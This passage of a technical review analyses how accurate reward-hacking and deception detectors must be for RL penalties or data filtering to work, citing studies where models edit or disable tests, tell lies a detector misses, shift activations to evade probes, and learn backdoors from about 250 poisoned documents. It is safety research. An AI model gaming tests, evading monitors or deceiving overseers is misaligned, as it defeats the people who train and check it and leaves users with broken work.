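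### Flipping groups and flipping rollouts

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single outputs to have little effect beyond slowing convergence. Plesner and colleagues found the reverse, and their algebra explains why. Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens to a share *f* of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − *f*)*A* + *f*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*f*)*A*

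With 10% of groups inverted, the signal keeps 80% of its strength. Flipping the rewards of 10% of rollouts individually also lowers J to 0.8, but it adds variation within each group, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. On a problem the policy solves 90% of the time, the signal falls to about 62% of its clean strength. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the same factor, J times the ratio of clean to noisy standard deviation, scales the expected gradient of a full language model, so the result doesn't depend on treating the policy as a single number.

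Flipping each rollout's reward separately also creates false differences between rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, inverting the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the group has no effect on training. When each rollout has a 10% chance of a flip, 57% of such groups contain at least one. If only one rollout is flipped, it gets an advantage of −2.6, and training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel out on average, but they add noise to training.

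A detector that examines one rollout at a time will probably make errors more like the separate flips, so the tolerance for group flips is a poor guide to how accurate it must be. Real checkers' errors may fall somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a maths checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts on the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of that.

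### Models that improve on almost any reward

The effect of noise also depends on the model. Lv and colleagues found that noise badly affected Llama-3.1-8B, and according to Gupta and Joshi the model collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, where J is still 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. But in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on harder maths problems, the Llama model was the one that noise barely affected, so Llama models aren't generally more fragile than Qwen models. That Llama model also scored lower at J = 0.7 (51.0) than at J = 0.3 (52.6), which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

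Some of the apparent tolerance for errors exists because certain models need to learn little from the reward. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space. Since it got that far with no information about correctness, a score of 72% with a noisy reward is weak evidence that the reward taught it anything.

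Completely random rewards are a harder case for the theory, which predicts no progress at J = 0. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, such rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has, and another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated calculation problems, random rewards gave the same model at most marginal and unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance, much as the theory predicts for J ≤ 0.

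### Training budget, KL penalty and clipping

The theory guarantees full recovery only if training continues long enough. Most experiments run for a fixed number of steps or passes through the data, so slower learning lowers the final score.

A KL penalty can make the loss from noise permanent. This penalty, commonly added to the training objective, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the one training started from. Noise weakens the reward's effect on the policy but leaves the penalty at full strength. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a balance point that depends on J, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty the balance point is strictly worse with noise than without it, however long training lasts.

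How much worse depends on the strength of the penalty, β. The effect is easiest to calculate when the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, in which case the odds of a good answer at the balance point are

final odds = reference odds × e^(J/β)

Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the final success rate is more than 99.9% for perfect rewards and about 83% for J = 0.3. With β = 0.01, both exceed 99.9%. Random errors should therefore barely lower the final success rate when the KL penalty is weak, and a large drop more likely means that training was too short or unstable.

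Clipping limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. Rad and colleagues calculate that it hardly affects the average direction of learning when steps are small, but it can limit the damage from an unusually misleading batch. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping in their main experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that the noisy score rose by about 6 points when El Mansouri and colleagues restored it in a short test.

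Lv and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty and used errors that affected whole questions, both of which favour a small loss. El Mansouri and colleagues combined individual flips with a fixed number of passes, a KL penalty and no clipping. Their results show that a developer with a fixed budget can lose a great deal even when J is well above 0. This is consistent with the J = 0 boundary, because in their analysis noisy rewards with positive J should still leave a policy better than its starting point.

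In their survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that random errors mostly delay learning, whereas errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stall or destroy learning even when they are rare at first. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies they found that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few of the models exceeded 32 billion parameters.

Their survey also reports error rates for real verifiers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model judging the same benchmark wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. Both values are well above zero, but the verifiers' errors are not random, so the experiments above probably give too favourable a picture of the language model in particular.

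### Errors that do no harm

Random errors affect all bad answers alike. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead study rewards that are wrong about particular outputs. They find that some of these errors are harmless and a few speed up learning.

Their explanation rests on how policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO and PPO, share out probability. In the simplest case, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

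probability of the output × its advantage

The score of a common, mediocre output can therefore grow faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose the best output earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best output has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42, but the mediocre one is 20 times as common, so its score grows more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon produces almost only the mediocre output. The average reward is then close to 0.8, no output has much of an advantage, and learning nearly stops.

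Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. Only the best output then has an above-average reward, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily long if the best output is initially rare enough.

Two kinds of error generally make little difference. One is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's average reward, provided the output isn't the best one available, because training doesn't shift probability toward such outputs. The other is a wrong reward for an output that the policy hardly ever produces. This second result gives little reassurance about rare hacks, because it covers only a limited period of training, and the initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that period grows. Shang and colleagues also class a high reward for a bad output as harmful, which includes full marks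 for a hack.

The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. But in some cases with an equally uneven start, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed without it.

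### When the detector is not the whole reward

In all of the flipping experiments, the noisy verdict was the main source of reward, so any positive J pushed training towards good answers. Developers usually add a misbehaviour detector to a reward that already favours the hack, however, and the detector has to outweigh that advantage before it can change the direction of training.

In the group of 16 rollouts from the first section, the hack earned 2.4 points more than the average honest attempt. With a penalty of 3.0 and random errors, a detector with J = 0.3 would reduce that lead by 0.9 points on average. The policy would keep learning to hack, even though J is well above zero.

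## How accurate must a detector be for a penalty to work?

A penalty works when hacking earns less reward, on average, than an honest attempt. If the detector's errors are random, simple arithmetic gives the required accuracy. It depends on the size of the penalty and on how often honest attempts succeed, so a detector that works in one training run can fail in another.

### The break-even condition

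Suppose a hack earns R_h before any penalty, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s* and then earns R_c. Each flag costs λ. Any reward that hacks and honest attempts both earn, such as the 0.5 points for code that compiles, cancels out. The average rewards are then

hack: R_h − λ × TPR

honest attempt: *s* × R_c − λ × FPR

Honesty pays more if

λ × J > R_h − *s* × R_c

The right-hand side is the hack's lead without a detector, and the left-hand side is how much of that lead the penalty removes. False alarms count against the detector because they lower the reward for honest work. If J is 0, no penalty is large enough. Instead of using a threshold, some developers subtract a penalty proportional to the detector's score. The same condition then applies, with J replaced by the average score of hacks minus that of honest work.

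GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of the advantages, so the condition is a good guide to the average direction of training.

In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a hack and a correct solution both earn 3.0 points for passing the tests, and the standard penalty is also 3.0. The model solved about 35% of problems at the point where hacking usually broke out. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both hacks and honest work. Including the 0.5 points for compiling, the averages are

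hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Without a detector, the hack scores 3.0 − 1.05 = 1.95 points more than honest behaviour, so with a penalty of 3.0, honest behaviour scores higher only if J is above 0.65. A detector that errs equally often on both classes needs an accuracy above 82.5% to achieve this. At 75% accuracy, such a detector is far better than a coin toss, but the hack would still score higher.

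When the penalty, the hack's reward and the reward for a correct answer are all equal, as they are here, the condition becomes J > 1 − *s*, where 1 − *s* is the failure rate of honest attempts. The table shows the accuracy the detector must exceed for other solve rates and penalties, again assuming equal error rates on both classes.

| Honest attempts that succeed | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 3.0 | Penalty of 6.0 |
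|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | impossible | 90% | 70% |
| 35% | impossible | 82.5% | 66% |
| 50% | impossible | 75% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% |

With a penalty of 1.5, a hack keeps at least half of its 3.0 points even if the detector catches it every time. So no detector can make honest attempts score higher on average than hacks until the model solves more than half of the problems.

### Problems the model cannot solve

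The solve rate of 35% is an average over many problems, but GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same problem. On problems the model never solves, *s* is 0 and λ × J has to exceed 3.0 points. With a penalty of 3.0, a perfect detector only makes the rewards for a hack and an honest failure equal, at 0.5 each, and a 90% accurate detector leaves the hack with a higher expected reward. Training can therefore reinforce hacks on the hardest problems even when honest attempts earn more reward on average.

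An earlier post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, *Steering RL Training* (2025), describes a run that seems to have failed this way. The run used a simulated detector with 90% accuracy. After about 50 steps, the detector missed a few hacks and training reinforced them. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly a fifth of rollouts. The average hack then earned about 0.8 points, while an honest failure earned 0.5.

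The post suggests that a penalty of 4.0 would have prevented this by lowering the average hack to −0.1. The comparison leaves out false alarms on honest failures. If the detector flags 10% of them, honest failures average 0.2 points under a penalty of 3.0 and 0.1 under 4.0. The larger penalty still makes hacking the worse choice, but only by 0.2 points. For a detector with J = 0.8, the break-even penalty on an unsolvable problem is 3.75.

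The solve rate also changes during training. As the policy learns the task, *s* rises, which increases the expected reward for honesty and lowers the accuracy the detector needs. If the policy turns to hacking instead, it may lose the ability to solve problems, which lowers *s* and raises the required accuracy. This feedback could explain why most runs in the post either hardly hacked at all or ended up hacking 40–60% of the time.

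### Simulated detectors in ten runs each

In their longer study, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made random errors and were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate, and trained ten models against each. At a solve rate of 35%, the break-even condition gives the following averages.

| Accuracy | J | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
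| 70% | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The formula predicts that honesty should earn more reward than hacking only with the 90% detector. As detector accuracy rose, hacking occurred in fewer runs and coding performance improved. This is only modest support for the formula, because almost any theory would predict that more accurate detectors work better. A sharper test would compare detectors just above and just below 82.5%.

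The simulated 70% and 90% detectors matched or outperformed a real probe and a real language-model judge of similar or higher measured accuracy. Evasion was part of the reason, but the real detectors also started below the break-even point, which is a J of 0.65 at a solve rate of 35%. On labelled coding answers, the probe had a J of 0.41 and the judge had 0.64, so hacking would have earned more reward on average than honest attempts even if the detectors' error rates had never changed.

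### The earlier study with three runs

*Steering RL Training* used the same model, the same exploit and the same penalty of 3.0, but only three runs per setting and 200 training steps instead of 400. Its results fit the formula less well. Only one of its penalty runs ended with more than 20% hacking, and that run used the simulated 90% detector, although hacking should have earned more reward with the 70% detector. With three runs per setting, chance could easily produce this reversal.

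One result in the same post is harder to explain. Wong, Engels and Nanda used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, as a judge. It was only about 50% accurate at identifying hacks during training, but it caught 85–95% of them, and the penalty still protected the policy from learning to hack. When hacks are rare, an accuracy of 50% implies an FPR of about 50%, so J was roughly 0.4. If the judge's errors had been random, hacking should have earned much more reward than not hacking, even with the penalty.

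The judge's errors may not have been random. Before training, its accuracy was 67% if only successful hacks counted as misbehaviour, but 84% if attempts also counted. So some of the answers it wrongly flagged as successful hacks had tried to exploit the tests without gaining from it. Penalising those answers could discourage the habit that leads to successful hacks. But the policy also learned much less about coding with the judge than with the probe or perfect labels, so many of the false alarms were probably ordinary work.

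The best practical result in the post came from a probe that was about 80% accurate during training. No run with the probe penalty produced more than three hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an intermediate version of the study, also reported that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

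In the longer study, however, the policy hacked in most runs with the standard probe penalty. The earlier probe's training data consisted of examples of this exploit and two similar ones, and its AUC was 0.99. The later probe's data consisted of unrelated examples of deception, and its AUC on coding answers was 0.84. The later runs also lasted twice as long, which gave the policy more time to find the exploit and adapt to the probe. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the exploit itself, hacking fell again, although they tested it on an easier set of problems. The training data therefore probably explains much of the difference.

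### A lie detector that needed twice the break-even rate

The break-even condition assumes that the policy cannot choose which hacks the detector misses. If it can, the detector may have to be much more accurate. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a chatbot that could mislead users about facts in its instructions. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children and can admit or deny this when an executive asks.

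They gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Their lie detector influenced only the labels from which a reward model learned, and the policy then trained on the reward model's scores. False alarms cost nothing in this scheme, because a careful labeller would review each flagged answer and clear the truthful ones. The TPR therefore takes the place of J. The average reward for a lie is

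2 × (1 − TPR) − TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR

The average reward for lying falls below the reward for telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. With GRPO, however, deceptive policies dominated until the true positive rate reached about 0.7. At that rate, if lies were caught at random, lying would earn −0.1 on average and telling the truth would earn 1.

One explanation is that policies learned to tell the kinds of lie the detector missed. Errors in the reward model could also have led it to reward some lies more than it should have, given the labels. Cundy and Gleave found that a stronger KL penalty towards an honest reference model helped keep policies truthful. So the break-even rate is best read as a minimum, which a real detector may need to exceed by a wide margin.

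### Larger and smaller penalties

Developers can compensate for a weak detector with a larger penalty, as long as J is positive. But even a good detector can fail to prevent cheating if the penalty is too small. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with an accurate detector that reads a coding model's activations as it writes. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems and let it edit the visible tests. Passing those tests earned 1 point, whether or not the model had cheated, and the penalty was λ times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1.

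The table compares their results with the break-even condition. The second column assumes that 30% of honest attempts succeed, which is close to what the well-behaved policies achieved. For this kind of penalty, J is the difference between the average scores of hacks and honest work. The runs with λ = 2 used a slightly different setup, in which 85% of passing answers involved cheating when there was no penalty.

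| Penalty (λ) | J needed | Share of passing answers that cheated | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | impossible | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 3% | 27% |

With λ = 0.5, a detected hack still earned at least half a point, more than the average honest attempt, and the penalty had almost no effect. With λ = 1, the policy was still cheating on 30% of its passing answers in the first 120 steps. When Jiang and colleagues continued six of these runs, cheating fell to zero between steps 260 and 360. This suggests a penalty slightly above break-even can work but takes longer.

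A second detector, which used the model's internal response to a question about its own honesty, did better at λ = 0.5 and reduced cheating to 53%. The formula allows for a partial effect like this because problems differ in difficulty. Even a half-point penalty gives honesty a higher expected reward than cheating on problems that the model solves more than half of the time.

Detection errors complicate all of these comparisons. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) removed those errors. In its puzzles, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that checks it, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the check always pass. Comparing both files with the originals exposes every hack, so J is 1.

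A genuine solution earned 1 point, a failure earned 0 and a hack earned 1 − *p*. Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of *p* = 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had first fine-tuned it on worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, the fine-tuned model hacked more than 96% of the time.

All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The rate of genuine solutions recovered and kept improving. By contrast, a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests suppressed hacking quickly but reduced genuine solutions to zero.

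The smallest penalty worked even though a hack still earned 0.75 points. At that reward, honest attempts earn more on average than hacks only if the model solves more than 75% of the puzzles. But a genuine solution always earned more than a hack, so training could raise the solve rate even while hacking had the higher average reward. Once the average reward on a puzzle passed 0.75, training would begin to make hacks less frequent. The model could reach that level, since it solved about 78% of puzzles when Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from its fine-tuning data. On a task that the model could not learn so well, a penalty this small would probably have failed.

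The larger penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on problems from the coding site LeetCode.

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0 points with their much less accurate deception probe, using the standard threshold, where J was 0.41 on labelled answers. These penalties remove about 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5 points of the hack's lead, and only the largest exceeds the 1.95 points needed at a solve rate of 35%. As the formula predicts, the smallest penalty did not reduce hacking, and larger ones were more effective.

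They also varied the threshold while keeping the penalty at 3.0. The strictest threshold caught 13% of hacks and removed less than 0.4 points of the lead, and it too failed completely. In both failures, the policy learned to hack despite the penalties, without needing to evade the probe first. The loosest threshold caught 88% of hacks and removed about 1.4 points. It suppressed more hacking than the formula predicts, and in at least one run hacking never broke out.

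This may be because the formula describes averages over many hacks, whereas whether a new exploit takes hold may depend on a few early rollouts. In *Steering RL Training*, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. If a detector catches nearly all of the first few hacks, the behaviour may disappear by chance before training can reinforce it. This would favour a high TPR even if it meant many false alarms, and it could also help explain why the inaccurate judge succeeded.

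### What false alarms cost

A penalty applies one number to a whole output and doesn't identify which line of code caused the flag. The policy has to learn from many rollouts that overwriting the tests leads to penalties. When a poor detector flags honest work, training makes every part of that answer less likely, including the good code.

Take a group of 16 honest rollouts, of which 4 solve the problem. Without flags, each solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Now suppose the detector wrongly flags one solution and one failure and penalizes each by 3.0 points.

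| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unflagged solutions | 3.5 | +1.81 |
| 1 flagged solution | 0.5 | −0.26 |
| 11 unflagged failures | 0.5 | −0.26 |
| 1 flagged failure | −2.5 | −2.32 |

Training now discourages a correct solution as if it had failed. Its strongest effect in the group is to discourage the flagged failure, which is no worse than the other eleven failures.

If false alarms are random, correct answers still earn 3.0 points more than failures on average, but the training signal shrinks, as it does with randomly flipped rewards. The next table shows the average gap between the advantages of correct and failed answers, relative to training without false alarms. It assumes a large group of honest rollouts and a solve rate of 35%.

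| Honest rollouts flagged | Penalty of 3.0 | Penalty of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 62% |
| 30% | 72% | 46% |
| 50% | 69% | 43% |

Doubling the penalty therefore helps a weak detector to deter hacking but slows learning of the task.

In *Steering RL Training*, penalty runs with more accurate detectors tended to end with better coding performance (correlation 0.75). Hacking can hardly explain most of this correlation, because only one of those runs ended with much hacking. At the same detector accuracy, dropping flagged rollouts from training led to coding performance 2.3 percentage points higher, on average, than penalising them.

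With perfect labels, policies trained under a penalty solved more problems than policies trained in an environment with no loophole. So the penalty itself need not harm learning, and the detector can make some errors before performance falls below that of ordinary training.

Heavy penalties on honest work can also make the policy stop attempting the task. Wong and colleagues describe runs in which the probe penalised so many honest attempts that most rollouts in a group had negative rewards. A few worthless answers that the probe didn't flag scored higher than the others, so training reinforced them until the policy produced little else. Some were valid but useless programs, such as one that printed "Hello, world!", and others were empty or full of blank lines.

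Such collapses affected only 12 of 670 runs, but they occurred in 40% of runs that combined the largest penalty weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for almost every answer. At the largest weight, the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution from the start of training, so the probe's score influenced training more than correctness did.

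This suggests a second break-even condition. A trivial program that compiles and avoids the detector earns 0.5 points. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + *s* × R_c − λ × FPR. Trying to solve the problem pays more only if

λ × FPR < *s* × R_c

This condition matters when the detector doesn't flag trivial programs, as happened with the probe in the runs that collapsed. The first condition then sets a minimum for the penalty, and the second sets a maximum. If a detector's errors were truly random, it would flag trivial programs as often as genuine attempts, and the second condition wouldn't matter. The table applies both conditions to the deception probe at a solve rate of 35%.

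| Probe threshold | TPR | FPR | Minimum penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 16 | 131 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 | 2.6 |

At the loosest threshold, no penalty satisfies both conditions, even though J is higher there than at the other two. A penalty large enough to deter hacking would also make an unflagged trivial answer more rewarding than honest work. At the strictest threshold, the range of penalties that satisfy both conditions is wide, but a penalty of 16 points or more would let a single false alarm dominate its group. The middle threshold leaves the most practical range, and only one of the three penalties that Wong and colleagues tried there, 6.0, falls inside it.

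These limits are rough, because they rely on error rates from before training and on an average solve rate. A policy may also take a long time to discover an answer that reliably escapes the detector. In the run at the loosest threshold where hacking never broke out, the probe at first flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them honest. The policy gradually changed its activations until the probe flagged almost nothing, rather than collapsing into trivial answers.

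A very accurate detector permits much larger penalties. Jiang and colleagues used a penalty of up to ten times the reward for passing the tests, and the policy still produced honest passing answers in about 30% of attempts. At that penalty and solve rate, the detector's scores on honest work can average at most about 0.03 under the second condition. Their detector ranked hacks above honest answers to the same problem about 98% of the time, so its scores on honest work may well have been low enough.

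### Easier problems

Developers can use a less accurate detector if they choose easier problems, because hacking has a smaller reward advantage when the model solves more problems honestly. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 programming problems. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. With a penalty of 3.0, a detector with equal error rates on hacks and non-hacks would need to be more than 90% accurate on the hard set, 81% on the medium set and 75.5% on the easy set. The required accuracy falls further if the model gets better at the task.

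Models hacked less often on the easier sets, both with and without a detector. With no detector, models hacked in every run on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set. Hacking began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and models trained on that set scored about 4 percentage points higher on a common set of test problems.

On easy problems, 40% of the undetected runs stayed honest, probably because training pushes less strongly towards the first few hacks when honest solutions are common. In the group of 16 from the first section, where 3 of the other rollouts solved the problem, the hack's advantage was +1.73. With 7 solutions it would be +1.0, and with 15 it would be 0. A rare hack therefore spreads more slowly on easy problems, and the policy has more time to learn honest solutions that earn just as much. The break-even condition does not explain these honest runs, because without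 a penalty a guaranteed 3.0 points always beats an honest attempt that might fail.

Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems only delay hacking, and found almost no change in hacking or coding performance. However, a developer can't always choose easy problems, because a model that already solves most of its training problems has less to learn from them. The benefit also varied between tasks. Easier questions helped reduce sycophancy in a medical-advice task, but in a biography-writing task with a probe, easier subjects led to slightly more hacking.

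## How accurate must a detector be for filtering to work?

A filter only discards what the detector flags, so false alarms do less harm than when flagged outputs are penalised. Misses can do more harm, because filtering doesn't train the model to avoid misbehaviour. The number of misses a developer can tolerate depends on whether the filter runs once over a fixed dataset or at every step of reinforcement learning.

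### What a filter leaves in a dataset

Suppose a share π of a dataset misbehaves. A filter keeps a share 1 − TPR of the misbehaving examples and a share 1 − FPR of the honest ones. The misbehaving share of the remaining data is

π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)]

If 10% of the original data contains misbehaviour, filtering with a detector that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% reduces that share to about 1.2%. If half of the data contains misbehaviour, the share falls to about 9.5%. The filter multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), which is about 0.105 for this detector whatever the base rate.

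Misses affect this factor much more than false alarms do. Lowering the TPR from 90% to 80% doubles the remaining odds of misbehaviour. To double them through false alarms, the FPR would have to rise from 5% to more than 50%.

The table applies the formula to some of the detectors that Wong and colleagues tested on coding answers.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Hacks left, from 10% | Hacks left, from 50% |
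|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, threshold 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 47% |
| Deception probe, threshold 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 35% |
| Deception probe, threshold 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 2.2% | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 12% |

J is a poor guide to how clean the filtered dataset will be. The probe at its loosest threshold has a J of 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the Qwen judge, but it leaves a cleaner dataset. It also discards 40% of the honest examples, which a developer with plenty of data may not mind.

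Large reductions require a very high TPR. With an FPR of 5%, cutting misbehaviour from 10% to 1% of the data requires a TPR of about 91%, and cutting it to 0.1% requires about 99%. The formula holds even when a detector's errors are systematic, if developers measured the rates on similar data. But the remaining misbehaviour will then mostly be the kinds the detector misses.

### How small a remainder is safe?

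Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 15,599 worked examples, of which roughly 190, or about 1.2%, contained hacks. Their only filter was to keep examples that passed the tests, and the hacks passed too. The detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would leave the same share of hacks in a dataset that started with 10%.

The models still hardly ever hacked straight after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded hacks as highly as solutions, then amplified the behaviour in some of them. Six of the models had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Gupta and Joshi count two of these six, both Qwen models, as hacking when fine-tuning came first. The hacking rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, stayed close to zero.

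The fine-tuning data also seems to have influenced how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on the contaminated examples, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found the loophole through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead. If a filter misses one kind of hack, a model trained on the filtered data may therefore learn that kind.

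When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked during reinforcement learning. They recommend such filtering where developers can verify a fixed dataset, because they only have to verify it once. But filtering cannot stop a model from hacking if it finds the loophole on its own, as two of the eight models did.

It is unclear whether the share of bad examples matters or their number. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. A larger share made hacking start earlier, and in two of the models it also led to more hacking in the end. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate, for example, levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at 45–52% when 10% or 20% were.

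They attribute the difference to the share of hacks. But every dataset was the same size, so the number of hacks rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400. Comparing these results with their main experiment helps separate the two. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the main experiment's 15,599 examples, about 190 of which were hacks, but about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples with only 100 hacks. For this model, at least, the honest examples appear to have diluted the effect of the hacks.

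The effect of deliberate poisoning can depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. One possible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't show the model any other way to respond to it.

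If safety depends on the number of bad examples left after filtering, rather than their proportion, the FPR has no effect on it, and the required TPR rises with the size of the dataset. To leave no more than 250 poisoned documents, a filter needs a TPR of 97.5% if the dataset started with 10,000 of them, and 99.975% if it started with a million.

Clean data might even strengthen a backdoor. If the data includes similar examples without the trigger, the contrast could help the model learn to produce the bad behaviour only when the trigger is present.

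The amount of bad data a filter can safely miss for one model may be unsafe for a larger one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad data. One of its three scenarios was imperfect data curation, which is the closest of the three to a filter that misses some bad data.

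Misses also do more harm than false alarms in another training method, inoculation prompting. Developers take the training examples that contain a bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for it, so that the model learns to misbehave only when asked. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* found that treating bad examples as safe quickly caused the behaviour to appear without the instruction, while treating good examples as unsafe did comparatively little harm.

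### Learning to hack from honest answers

Even a perfect filter may not prevent misbehaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) generated coding solutions with a system prompt that encouraged hacking. They removed every solution that contained a hack and trained the model on the rest, without the system prompt. The model then hacked more often than it had before training, even on problems from the same distribution as the training set.

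The training set contained only 146 examples, so the researchers could inspect many of them by hand. They found and removed two or three hacks that their language-model judge had missed. Overlooked hacks are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The more likely explanation is that the filter judged only the final answer, while the model also trained on the preceding reasoning, which the system prompt had influenced. Half of the reasoning traces contained a mention of a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong. Training on these traces could teach the model to think about the tests, which could lead to hacks on new problems.

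That may not be the whole explanation, because seven of the ten traces that one researcher sampled looked innocent. The system prompt also makes this an artificial case. But it shows that a TPR of 100% on final answers doesn't guarantee a clean dataset if other parts of the examples encourage the same behaviour. More generally, training data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

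### Why filtering slows hacking but cannot reverse it

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces new hacks in every batch, and training reinforces the ones that the filter misses. Suppose the policy hacks in a share *p* of rollouts, and the average hack earns *D* points more than the average honest attempt. As in the earlier model of random errors, treat the policy as a single number, its log-odds of hacking. If the algorithm compares each remaining rollout with the average of those that remain, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the log-odds of hacking grow at a rate proportional to

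*p*(1 − *p*) × *D* / [(1 − *p*)/(1 − TPR) + *p*/(1 − FPR)]

Without a filter, the expression in square brackets is 1. While hacks are rare, it is about 1/(1 − TPR), so the filter multiplies the growth rate of hacking by about 1 − TPR. A detector with a TPR of 90% cuts the growth rate to about a tenth.

But the growth rate stays positive as long as *D* is positive and the filter misses any hacks, because the missed hacks still earn more than honest work. By contrast, a penalty of 3.0 with the 90% accurate detector from the previous section turned the hack's lead of 1.95 points into a deficit of 0.45. Filtering with the same detector leaves the lead at 1.95 and only makes training act on it less often.

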